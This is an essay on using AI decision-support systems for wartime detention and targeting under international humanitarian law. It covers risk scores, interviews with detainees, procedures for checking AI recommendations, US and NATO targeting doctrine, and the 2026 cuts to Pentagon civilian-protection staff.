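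When it is unclear whether a captive who took part in the fighting qualifies as a prisoner of war, Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the captors to treat the person as one until a "competent tribunal" has decided. Software that matches the captive's face to a photograph of an enemy unit could help the tribunal. If the software finds no match, that can at most create doubt, and the captive keeps the Convention's protection while the doubt lasts.

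A state may intern civilians only as an exception, and the Fourth Geneva Convention requires it to justify each case.

| Person held | What the state must show | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Captured member of enemy forces | Membership of those forces | A tribunal, if the person's status is in doubt (Third Convention, Article 5) |
| Enemy civilian in the state's own territory | Its security makes internment "absolutely necessary" (Fourth Convention, Article 42) | A court or administrative board, promptly and then every six months (Article 43) |
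| Civilian in occupied territory | Internment is necessary for "imperative reasons of security" (Article 78) | A competent body, promptly and then every six months (Article 78) |
| Person interned in a non-international conflict | The treaties set no grounds | The treaties set no procedure |

The Convention does not list the acts that justify internment, but the ICRC's *Civilian internment in international armed conflict* (2024) describes the standard as high in both kinds of territory. EJIL: Talk! gives examples of acts that could meet it, including gathering operational intelligence and financing specific military operations. *The internment of protected persons and the Fourth Geneva Convention* (Orkin, 2024) recounts that the Yugoslavia tribunal required "serious and legitimate" reasons to think the person might seriously harm the state's security, for instance through sabotage. The state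 must also have concluded that milder measures, such as regular reporting to the police, would not be enough. It may not intern people to punish them or to put pressure on the enemy.

The drafters rejected a proposal to require an individual decision at the outset, because a state might urgently need to detain large numbers of people. The tribunal, several military manuals and the ICRC nevertheless interpret the Convention as requiring case-by-case decisions. A state that rounds up 500 people in a day must therefore eventually establish grounds for holding each of them. It would be tempted to use software that sorts them by risk.

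Article 75(3) of Additional Protocol I requires the authorities to tell detainees promptly, in a language they understand, why they are being held. Under Article 132 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, the authorities must release an internee as soon as the reasons for internment no longer exist.

The Fourth Convention regulates internment in a state's own territory and in occupied territory but has no specific rules on internment during an invasion. In its updated Commentary, which Henckaerts (2025) introduced in *Protecting civilians in good faith*, the ICRC considers that rules protecting individuals, including Article 78, can apply as soon as an invading force detains someone. EJIL: Talk! supports this reading but concedes that states could contest it as binding law. If states reject it, a civilian whom software picks out at an advancing army's checkpoint might have no right to a review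 under the Convention until an occupation begins.

Protection is even weaker in non-international armed conflicts, in which a state fights an armed group or armed groups fight each other. The ICRC's *Concluding report on persons deprived of their liberty* (2015) calls the detention rules for these conflicts "far less extensive". The ICRC's guidelines recommend "imperative security reasons" as the minimum standard everywhere, but they mix law with policy. *Legality and Limits of Security Detention in IHL* (2021) derives further limits on detention from court decisions and human rights law. According to *Algorithmic Detention and International Human Rights Law* (2021), the UN Human Rights Committee holds that states may not suspend the ban on arbitrary detention even in an emergency. But some states deny that human rights law binds them abroad.

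### What a risk score leaves open

Suppose a program's records contain 200 men who shared eight characteristics, and 30 of them later took part in attacks. The program gives the next man with those characteristics a score of 15%. If 1% of all men in the district take part in attacks, he is 15 times as likely to do so as the average man, which is a good reason to find out more about him. But if a state interned 200 men like him, about 170 of them would probably never have attacked anyone, and the score doesn't show whether he is one of those 170.

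The test under the Convention is whether this man's own activity makes it necessary to hold him now. The score does not measure necessity, because a dangerous man may still be manageable if he has to report to the police every week. It may also fail to reflect his present situation. His age group, his home village and his brother's membership of an armed group will probably be the same in six months. If the review board runs the same program on the same facts, it will get 15% again, even if he has long since broken with his brother.

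A score of 90% would be harder to dismiss, but its legal value would still depend on the data behind it. A score based on the suspect's purchases of detonators would summarise things he did, and officials could ask him about them. If the program used only his age, village and relatives, the state would be holding him for what other people did.

### Ashley Deeks's case for and against

Ashley Deeks, a US law professor, wrote on the ICRC's law and policy blog in 2019 that a judge had told her detention algorithms were unfair because they relied on other people's behaviour, whereas he considered only the person in front of him. Deeks accepted that this was partly true, and that IHL allows a state to detain people only for their individual activities. She still thought work on such algorithms should continue.

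She argued that a military might reasonably want to use an algorithm if tests showed it to be more reliable, and that the algorithm would sometimes recommend release. Officials would make the final decision, so they could still consider factors outside the data, such as remorse. She also suspected that judges draw on their memories of similar defendants, and so use "algorithms" of their own.

Deeks's best argument is the comparison with judges, because nobody can predict what a person will do without generalising from others. But a judge can explain the generalisation, and the detainee can argue that it doesn't apply to them. Leaving the decision to officials is a weaker safeguard because, as she acknowledged, automation bias could lead them to follow the score.

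The reliability of an AI system that scores people for detention is unusually hard to test. If a military interns everyone with a high score, it never learns which of them would have stayed peaceful, because it can observe only the people it releases. *Outsourcing humanity* (Hackett and Comninos, 2025) suggests "shadow" tests, in which the system runs during real operations without influencing decisions, and experts assess its outputs afterwards. These tests would protect detainees from an unproven system, but they would still reveal little about people whom officials detained on their own judgement.

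Deeks also warned of a "portability trap", in which an algorithm built for one society gives misleading results in another. American courts use tools trained on fairly objective data, including convictions that prosecutors had to prove. Militaries have rarely had to prove their records of who was a "threat" in the same way. If an army once detained people on the word of a spiteful informer, a program trained on its records would learn to flag people who resemble the informer's enemies.

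One of her questions was whether a military should release detainees with a low threat score unless an official makes a compelling case for holding them. This would be a safer use of the scores, and it fits the law well because the state bears the burden of justifying internment. A program that could only prompt releases would not by itself cause anyone to be detained, but staff might start to treat the absence of a low score as a reason to keep someone.

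### When the person can answer

Soldiers may have only seconds to decide whether to seize someone at a checkpoint. The decision to keep holding that person usually comes later, when they are disarmed and cannot leave. Lack of time is therefore a much weaker reason for not consulting another source than it would be for an attack on a rocket launcher.

A review board can find mistakes that officials missed, and release can end the harm, although it can't make up for the months already spent in a camp. But officials may check less carefully at the start if they expect a board to correct them. If the board then assumes that they checked, neither will have tested the AI output.

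The detainee's account is a new source that does not share the errors of the phone records or images behind the AI output, but it is not neutral. Fighters and civilians alike will usually deny belonging to an armed group, so a denial is almost worthless as evidence. A confession under torture is no better, because civilians confess under torture too. The Fourth Geneva Convention also forbids coercing people to obtain information. The useful parts of an account are details that someone else can confirm, such as an employer's name or a hospital appointment.

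The order of questions affects how strong the answers are as evidence. If an interviewer begins by listing the suspicious calls, the detainee can invent an explanation for each one. If the interviewer first asks about the detainee's work and daily routine, answers that happen to explain calls not yet mentioned are much stronger evidence. Article 75(3) allows this order because it requires the authorities to give reasons for the detention promptly, but not before the first question.

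Hackett and Comninos warn of a "double black-box effect", in which the authorities may not understand why the system flagged someone and may keep secret the part they do understand. Hackett and Comninos cite the lawyer Jelena Pejic's view that detainees need enough detail to challenge their internment immediately. A man told only that a computer rated him 87 out of 100 has no specific claim to dispute. They conclude that a system unable to give internees meaningful reasons is unlikely to comply with IHL. Secrecy also weakens the authorities' own check, because the detainee may be the only person who knows the innocent explanation.

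### The man who repairs phones

Suppose a man repairs phones in an occupied town and lives above his shop. An AI decision-support system flags anyone whose phone has been in contact with 10 or more phones linked to an armed group. His phone has been in contact with 14, and several of those phones have been at his address overnight.

The phone repairer's call and location data are all correct. Customers call him to ask whether their phones are ready, he calls the phones to test them, and some phones stay in his shop overnight. The location data seem to corroborate the call data, but his job explains both.

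Suppose 1% of the town's phones are linked to the group, and the repairer's phone has been in contact with those of 1,200 customers who are representative of the town. On average, 12 of their phones would be linked to the group. About three in four innocent repairers with that many customers would reach the threshold of ten linked phones, so the flag is almost no evidence against him. A baker in contact with 100 randomly chosen phones would have less than a one in a million chance of reaching it. The program treats both men alike because it has no data on their occupations, which either man could provide in a brief interview.

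The man's job does not clear him, because an armed group might pay a repairer to turn phones into detonators, and a busy shop is a good place to pass messages. The interviewer therefore asks how he keeps track of repairs, and he mentions a notebook. Officials collect the notebook and compare it with the phone records before telling him which calls look suspicious.

Suppose the notebook lists 12 of the 14 phones, and nearly all the calls with them fall between the day a customer left the phone and the day they collected it. Those 12 contacts then look like ordinary business. But he received calls from the other two phones after midnight for several weeks. The officials should ask him about those two and look for someone who can confirm his answer.

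If a repairman admits that he knew some customers were fighters, that does not settle whether he may be interned. The occupying power would need serious reasons to think that he threatened its security, and repairing a fighter's cracked screen hardly seems enough. If he might be doing more, officials should consider requiring him to report regularly or inspecting his shop, and may intern him only if such measures would be inadequate.

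If they do intern him and his file contains only the score, the board has no reasons to examine. His score may not have changed, because it rests on calls made before his arrest. The file should include the 14 numbers, the dates of the calls and a copy of the notebook, so the board can test the original reasoning and ask what has changed since.

### Direct contact with detainees

Recommendation 14 in the ICRC's annex applies once someone is in custody. States must ensure that AI does not worsen detainees' treatment or conditions, and authorities should keep direct contact with them. The ICRC expects this contact to build trust, help maintain order without force and reveal problems early. It warns that authorities who distance themselves from detainees lose insights they need to make well-informed decisions.

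Contact between guards and internees can also expose a mistaken detention. A guard who talks to the repairer every day may hear from other internees that the repairer once fixed their phones. A camera would probably miss this, and a program that tracks movement around the camp would not be designed to record it.

Militaries have an incentive to reduce contact between guards and detainees. Hackett and Comninos note that an AI system managing movement inside a camp could free some guards to fight. Just Security's *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* cites the Commentary's observation that cameras may also protect detainees by deterring guards from abusing them. The Commentary warns, however, that facial recognition and AI allow increasingly intrusive monitoring, and says that any use of biometric data must be proportionate to a legitimate purpose.

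These arguments support using cameras in addition to guards, because a camera may record a beating, but an internee who wants to name a witness needs a person to tell.

### Documented uses

Few uses of AI to choose whom to detain in armed conflict are publicly well documented. Hackett and Comninos name no armed force that does this. Deeks thought in 2019 that militaries might already be using predictive algorithms in secret, so the thin public record is only weak evidence that such use is rare.

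In March 2024, The New York Times reported that Israeli forces were using facial recognition in Gaza, and that in November 2023 the system had identified the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint as someone on a list of wanted people. Soldiers held him for two days before returning him to Gaza, and he said they told him his interrogation had been a mistake. An Israeli officer told the newspaper that the technology had sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants.

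The software may have recognised Abu Toha correctly, and the list may have been wrong to include him. If so, a more accurate match would not have helped him, and someone needed to check why his name was on the list.

The most detailed evidence comes from outside armed conflict, in China's Xinjiang region. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that police used with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combines data on residents and flags people for investigation. The app sent officers to question people who had done nothing illegal, such as those who used an unusual amount of electricity. Officers could record an innocent explanation, such as a new household appliance.

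The procedure included direct contact and a way to correct the output. But the authorities also sent people to political education camps that, according to Human Rights Watch, had no basis in Chinese law. Detainees there could not challenge their detention. An interview offers little protection if officials can hold someone without lawful grounds and no independent body can order a release.

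## Steps for checking an AI recommendation before it is acted on

Suppose an AI decision-support system labels a workshop on the edge of a town a drone factory, with 88% confidence, and recommends bombing it. A headquarters wants to strike the next evening, so an officer has a day to check the recommendation. It makes sense to start with the data the system used, because otherwise the officer can't tell which other evidence would be new.

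1. Open the output's provenance. The officer finds a satellite image, an intercepted phone call and a database entry. Knowing this prevents double counting, and it can reveal that an impressive score depends on one weak source.
2. Date every input. The image is four days old, the call three weeks and the database entry seven years. The date that matters is when someone collected the information, because a reviewer can re-approve an old entry without looking at the building. This step catches facts that have had time to change.
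3. Write down the fact on which the attack's legality depends. In this case, it is that an armed group is assembling drones in the workshop now. A crate of electric motors would not establish that, since a shop that repairs water pumps has them too. This step prevents the officer from carefully confirming the wrong thing, such as the coordinates.
4. Seek independent evidence, especially anything that could show the written sentence to be false. If the workshop repairs pumps, farmers will bring pumps to it. The officer asks for drone footage of the gate during working hours, and asks colleagues who run informants whether anyone knows the street. This step catches misread images and misleading proxies.
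5. Consult the no-strike list, which names sites such as hospitals and schools that forces may not attack, and then a public map. The list catches protected sites that the military has recorded, and the map catches some that it has not. The officer should also look at the neighbouring buildings. A clinic next door would not make the workshop civilian, but it could make the strike disproportionate.
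6. Have analysts outside the headquarters vet the intelligence. They may know that another agency has withdrawn its report of the phone call, or have a file that the officer can't open. They will add little if they only consult the same database.
7. Get legal advice. A legal adviser may notice that the file treats everyone who works in the building as a fighter. But the adviser can't discover that a label is false from a file that contains only the label, and so needs the sources, their dates and any contrary evidence too.
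8. Record the reasons, including the evidence against the attack and why the officer rejected it. An officer who struggles to write down a reason may realise that there isn't one. The record also tells whoever watches the target later which assumptions to test.
9. Look again just before the attack. The group may have moved out, or a family may have moved in upstairs. Only this step catches changes since the approval. It works only if the person watching knows the decisive fact and can reach someone able to stop the attack.

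Wolf describes two ways for a reviewer to test a proposed target. In a "plausibility test", the reviewer looks at some of the data the system used and asks whether the result seems right. Rereading the phone call is one such test, and may show that the software misunderstood it. The reviewer can also apply a feature that the system has not used. The footage of the gate adds such a feature, and could expose the error even if the software understood the call correctly. Wolf notes that added features take time and will lead reviewers to reject some genuine targets.

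### What US and NATO doctrine require

US and NATO targeting doctrine already contains most of these steps, although it is about targeting in general, not AI outputs. The US text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), and a newer edition may have changed some details. The NATO text is *AJP-3.9* (2021). In the table, "required" means the doctrine makes the step a normal part of every planned attack. Several of these requirements repeat legal duties, although doctrine itself is not law.

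| Step | US doctrine | NATO doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Recommended: a folder with the intelligence on the target | Required: a review of how accurate and credible the sources are |
| Dates of inputs | No separate step | No separate step |
| Decisive fact | Partly required: analysts establish the target's function | Partly required: analysts establish the target's function |
| Independent and contrary evidence | No separate step | No separate step |
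| No-strike list | Required | Required |
| Public maps | No separate step | No separate step |
| Vetting | Optional | Required, under the name "quality control" |
| Legal review | Required | Required |
| Record of reasons | Recommended: a file summarising the intelligence and expected damage | Required: formal records of decisions and advice |
| Last look | Required | Required |

Both doctrines call the legal review "validation". It also tests whether a target fits the commander's objectives.

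The US and NATO differ most on vetting. In the US system, a commander may ask the intelligence agencies to vet targets that seem easy to mischaracterise or that may also have civilian uses, but their answers do not limit the commander's authority to attack. *JP 3-60* explains that vetting every target would strain the agencies and leave them with too few resources for the riskiest ones. NATO has intelligence staff assess the accuracy of the intelligence behind every planned target, and coordinates this work at least one level above the headquarters running the operation. The result doesn't bind a NATO commander either, but some of the reviewers are further removed from the people who want the strike.

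The US reasoning is sensible, but it relies on the commander to recognise which targets are risky. A commander has little reason to request a second opinion on a school that the database lists as a naval facility.

Neither the US nor the NATO targeting cycle includes a separate step for seeking contrary evidence. NATO comes closer, because it holds those who carry out an attack responsible for facts that they "should reasonably have obtained" as well as those they had. The US text says that intelligence agencies should have another chance to raise concerns before an attack, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. That helps when an approval is old, but not when a recent approval is based on old data.

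A rule about dates would fit easily into existing procedures. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, a more detailed US manual treats target folders as incomplete and unfit for vetting if they lack notes on collateral damage and on what intelligence the attack would gain or lose. The Pentagon could treat a folder without a date for each source in the same way. The manual also gives a military reason for care, warning in bold that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies (quoted in Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

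Staff may also skip steps that doctrine requires. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI can generate target lists so long that people under time pressure omit validation or verification entirely.

### A check that can fall between two stages

Wolf divides the choice of a target into three main stages. During legal qualification, a force decides which kinds of people or objects it may attack. During classification, it decides whether a particular person or object belongs to one of those kinds. During identification and location, it establishes that the person or object it is about to hit is the one it classified.

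| Stage | Question about a suspected fighter | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | May we attack members of this group? | The force counts the group's clerks as fighters |
| Classification | Is this man a member? | He lent his phone to a member |
| Identification and location | Is he the man entering this house? | His brother is carrying the phone |

Before AI, a force rarely had to both classify and identify the same target. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform can classify him without knowing his name. A unit hunting a particular commander only has to identify him, because someone has already decided that he is a lawful target. When a system selects a man from phone data and finds him days later, the force must do both. Wolf points out that current targeting procedures do not distinguish between the two tasks.

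Without that distinction, people can easily fail to check whether the man is a member of the group. A validation board may confirm that the group's members are lawful targets, and a drone crew may confirm that a man has entered the right house. Each could assume that someone else has checked his membership. The crew can't check it from the air, because a fighter without a uniform looks like any other man.

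Errors at the two stages also compound. If each stage is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, about 19 attacks in 100 involve at least one mistake. A review that only repeats the classification cannot bring this below 10 in 100, because it leaves the other stage unchecked.

According to ProPublica, a US gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for more than an hour in 2015, killing 42 people, after the strike team mistook the building for a Taliban target. To prevent those deaths, someone had to confirm that the building in the gunner's sights was the one in the target file, which rereading the file could not do.

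### Checking 1,000 recommendations a day

If a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day and spends 20 minutes checking each, the checks take about 333 hours a day, or 42 eight-hour shifts. Filling those shifts seven days a week takes about 59 people, each working five days.

| Recommendations a day | Hours of checking | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 340 (the average daily number of US targets in Iran) | 113 | 15 |
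| 1,000 | 333 | 42 |
| 5,000 (the reported capacity of Maven with language models) | 1,667 | 209 |

In 20 minutes, an officer could probably read the provenance and dates of the data behind the recommendation, consult the no-strike list and a map, and write a short note. A new drone flight, outside vetting and legal advice would take longer, so 20 minutes is a minimum.

An army could assign some of the staff that AI frees up to checking its recommendations. If 20 people using Maven can match a cell of more than 2,000, the army could move 59 people into checking and still need over 1,900 fewer people. It is harder to find aircraft that can take another look and analysts who know the country. *JP 3-60* acknowledges that demand for intelligence collection has generally outpaced supply.

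A headquarters could also approve fewer targets. With 20 checkers, who can make 480 checks in an eight-hour day, it would approve no more than 480 targets a day. Some genuine targets would escape. Wolf argues that whether such a loss makes a precaution unfeasible depends partly on how often the system is wrong. Halving the errors prevents many more mistakes if 20 recommendations in 100 are wrong than if one in 100 is.

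In the example of 1,000 recommendations, suppose the headquarters would otherwise act on all of them and checking catches half of the mistakes. If two in ten recommendations are wrong, the checks prevent 100 mistaken attacks a day, with a little over three hours of work for each attack prevented. If one in 100 is wrong, they prevent five a day, with about 67 hours of work for each. Avoiding an attack on the wrong building is worth even 67 hours of staff time. A commander therefore needs a better reason than the workload to skip the check, such as that a mobile launcher will leave before the check is finished.

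The most practical approach is to spend more time checking riskier recommendations. A headquarters might spend five minutes on each of 600 low-risk recommendations, 20 minutes on each of 300 others, and an hour on each of the 100 riskiest. That takes 250 hours, or 32 eight-hour shifts, and gives the riskiest recommendations three times as much attention as a uniform 20-minute check would.

Grading recommendations by risk can fail in the same way as the targeting. If staff grade by the label in the database, a school listed as a naval facility goes into the low-risk group and gets only a five-minute check. Staff should grade by signs of risk that don't depend on the label, such as old data, nearby homes or a conflict with a public map. They should also give a random sample of the low-risk group the full hour-long check.

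Thirty such checks a day would bring the total to 35 shifts. If 2% of the low-risk recommendations were wrong and a full check always caught the error, the sample would have a 45% chance of finding at least one error on the first day and about a 99% chance within a week. Finding the error would come too late for anyone the force had already attacked, but the headquarters would learn that its grading was unsafe.

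Grading works best together with a limit on approvals. On a day with 3,000 recommendations, any that nobody has time to check should wait. Otherwise, recommendations will get the least checking on the first day of a war, when the lists are longest and the data oldest.

### Cross-checks that software can run

A program could look up every recommended location on a public map and flag those marked as schools, clinics or shops. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommended sites are civilian. The map labels 12 of them correctly but also labels 5% of the 980 military sites as civilian. The program then flags 61 sites, which a person could check in about 20 hours at 20 minutes each. About one in five of the flagged sites is civilian, compared with one in 50 on the original list.

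Eight of the 939 sites that the program did not flag are civilian. The program is therefore a good way to decide where to look first, but staff should not treat an unflagged site as cleared.

The map also has to be independent of the targeting system. ProPublica reports that maps had marked the Minab building as a school since at least 2013, before the wall went up between it and the naval base. The military's database still listed it as a target in 2026. The two could differ for so long because neither depended on the other.

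Public maps also have limits that better software won't remove. Remote areas may have no labels. Maps also rarely show who lives in a house, so they are of little use in deciding whether a man is a fighter. Hospital staff lists or the names of known aid workers would be more useful for checking a person, if the military can get them lawfully and without endangering the people named.

The ICRC suggests developing software that recognises protective emblems, or that tracks civilians and alerts forces to their presence. This software would detect signs that forces should not attack, so its developers would train it on different examples from those used to find targets. It could still share errors with the targeting software if both analyse the same video, because dust can hide a red cross as well as a rocket launcher.

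Independence may become harder to preserve as Maven grows. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Combining them could bring together facts previously held in separate databases, like the analyst's note about the Minab school. But if the software reduces two conflicting records to one label, it removes the disagreement that would have prompted someone to check. A merged system should therefore show both records, with their dates, whenever they conflict.

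### Interfaces, training, pauses and suspension

The ICRC wants developers to build interfaces that let users challenge an output without overwhelming them with information. For example, the officer checking the workshop could remove the intercepted call and see the score recalculated. If it fell from 88% to 35%, the officer would know that the case rested mainly on a three-week-old conversation. The screen could also show where developers had tested the system. The ICRC asks them to record the limits of their tests and tell users about them, including whether they tested the system only in simulations.

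The order of information also matters. Dorsey warns of anchoring, in which a first number influences later judgements. A commander who sees a program's estimate of three civilian deaths may stay close to three even after new information suggests ten. An interface could show the footage and population data first, and reveal the program's estimate only after the user has entered their own.

Under recommendation 12, armed forces should train every user in how the system produces its outputs, how enemies can fool it and how automation bias works, and then hold exercises in realistic settings. Trainers can use these exercises to measure what Wolf calls the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch. They could hide 20 false targets among 1,000 recommendations and count how many the staff reject. If the staff catch only eight, commanders will know before a war that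 their review misses more than half of the errors.

Deliberate pauses, which the ICRC discusses under "tactical patience", help only if someone uses the time. An hour's delay before striking the workshop does nothing if the officer only waits for the aircraft. A better rule would tie the pause to a task, such as watching the gate until the workers leave. For a fixed site, planners can often schedule that task days ahead without delaying the attack.

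The after-action reviews in recommendation 16 should also cover how people responded to the output. The same recommendation calls for a process to suspend a system with problems that affect its reliability, safety or legal compliance. The system should stay suspended until developers have modified and re-tested it and it has passed another review.

Commanders should agree in advance on what would make them suspend a system, because they will be reluctant to lose a useful tool in the middle of a campaign. Suppose that tests suggest 2% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers find five errors in a random sample of 50. If the true rate were still 2%, five or more errors would turn up in only about one sample in 300. That would be a strong reason to stop using the system for targeting while someone finds out what has changed. The calculation works only if reviewers can find out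 what was at each site, so a force needs people who investigate reports of civilian harm.

### The Pentagon's civilian-protection cuts

The United States created an organisation for much of this work and then dismantled most of it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly in response to the Kabul drone strike the year before, and in 2023 it opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to coordinate it. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that about 200 people had worked on the wider mission. They mapped where civilians lived and moved, helped commands prepare for attacks, and afterwards assessed what had gone wrong. Former staff estimated that about 90% of the mission was gone.

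The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon report with staffing figures for the centre, which had 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of that year. Two officials said the number was unchanged in July 2026. The team at US Central Command shrank from ten people to one, although ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign.

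The Pentagon also stopped work on a database of civilian harm. In May 2026 its inspector general reported that, after the cuts, the United States could not adequately protect civilians in conflict zones or track harm to them. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions used in Iran. Airwars has documented hundreds of incidents there, and one investigation is not enough to calculate a targeting system's error rate.

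Critics of the programme argued that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate when they need to act quickly. They have a point about duplication, since validation and the no-strike list both predate the centre. But someone has to keep the list accurate, and former staff told ProPublica that they would have started checking and updating it months before the war.

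It is unclear whether they would have prevented the strike on the Minab school. ProPublica did not establish whether the school was on the no-strike list, and one defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. Much of the criticism comes from people who lost their jobs in the cuts, including Wes Bryant, the centre's former chief of harm assessments. The staffing figures are stronger evidence because they come from the Pentagon's own report.

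The remaining staff have turned to AI. They used Maven to help develop a tool that gives commanders a fuller picture of civilians in an area, which a current official called a "better layer of protection". They also built a prototype assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. The Intercept gives no figure for accuracy. Faster assessments could leave much more time for checking, but only if the military still has people who can recognise a bad assessment.

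The Pentagon cannot formally close the centre without approval from Congress, and in July 2026 ten Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the cuts had left the department unable to meet its legal duties. Meanwhile, more units continue to gain access to AI recommendations. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported in October that all Marine Corps commands can now use the system.
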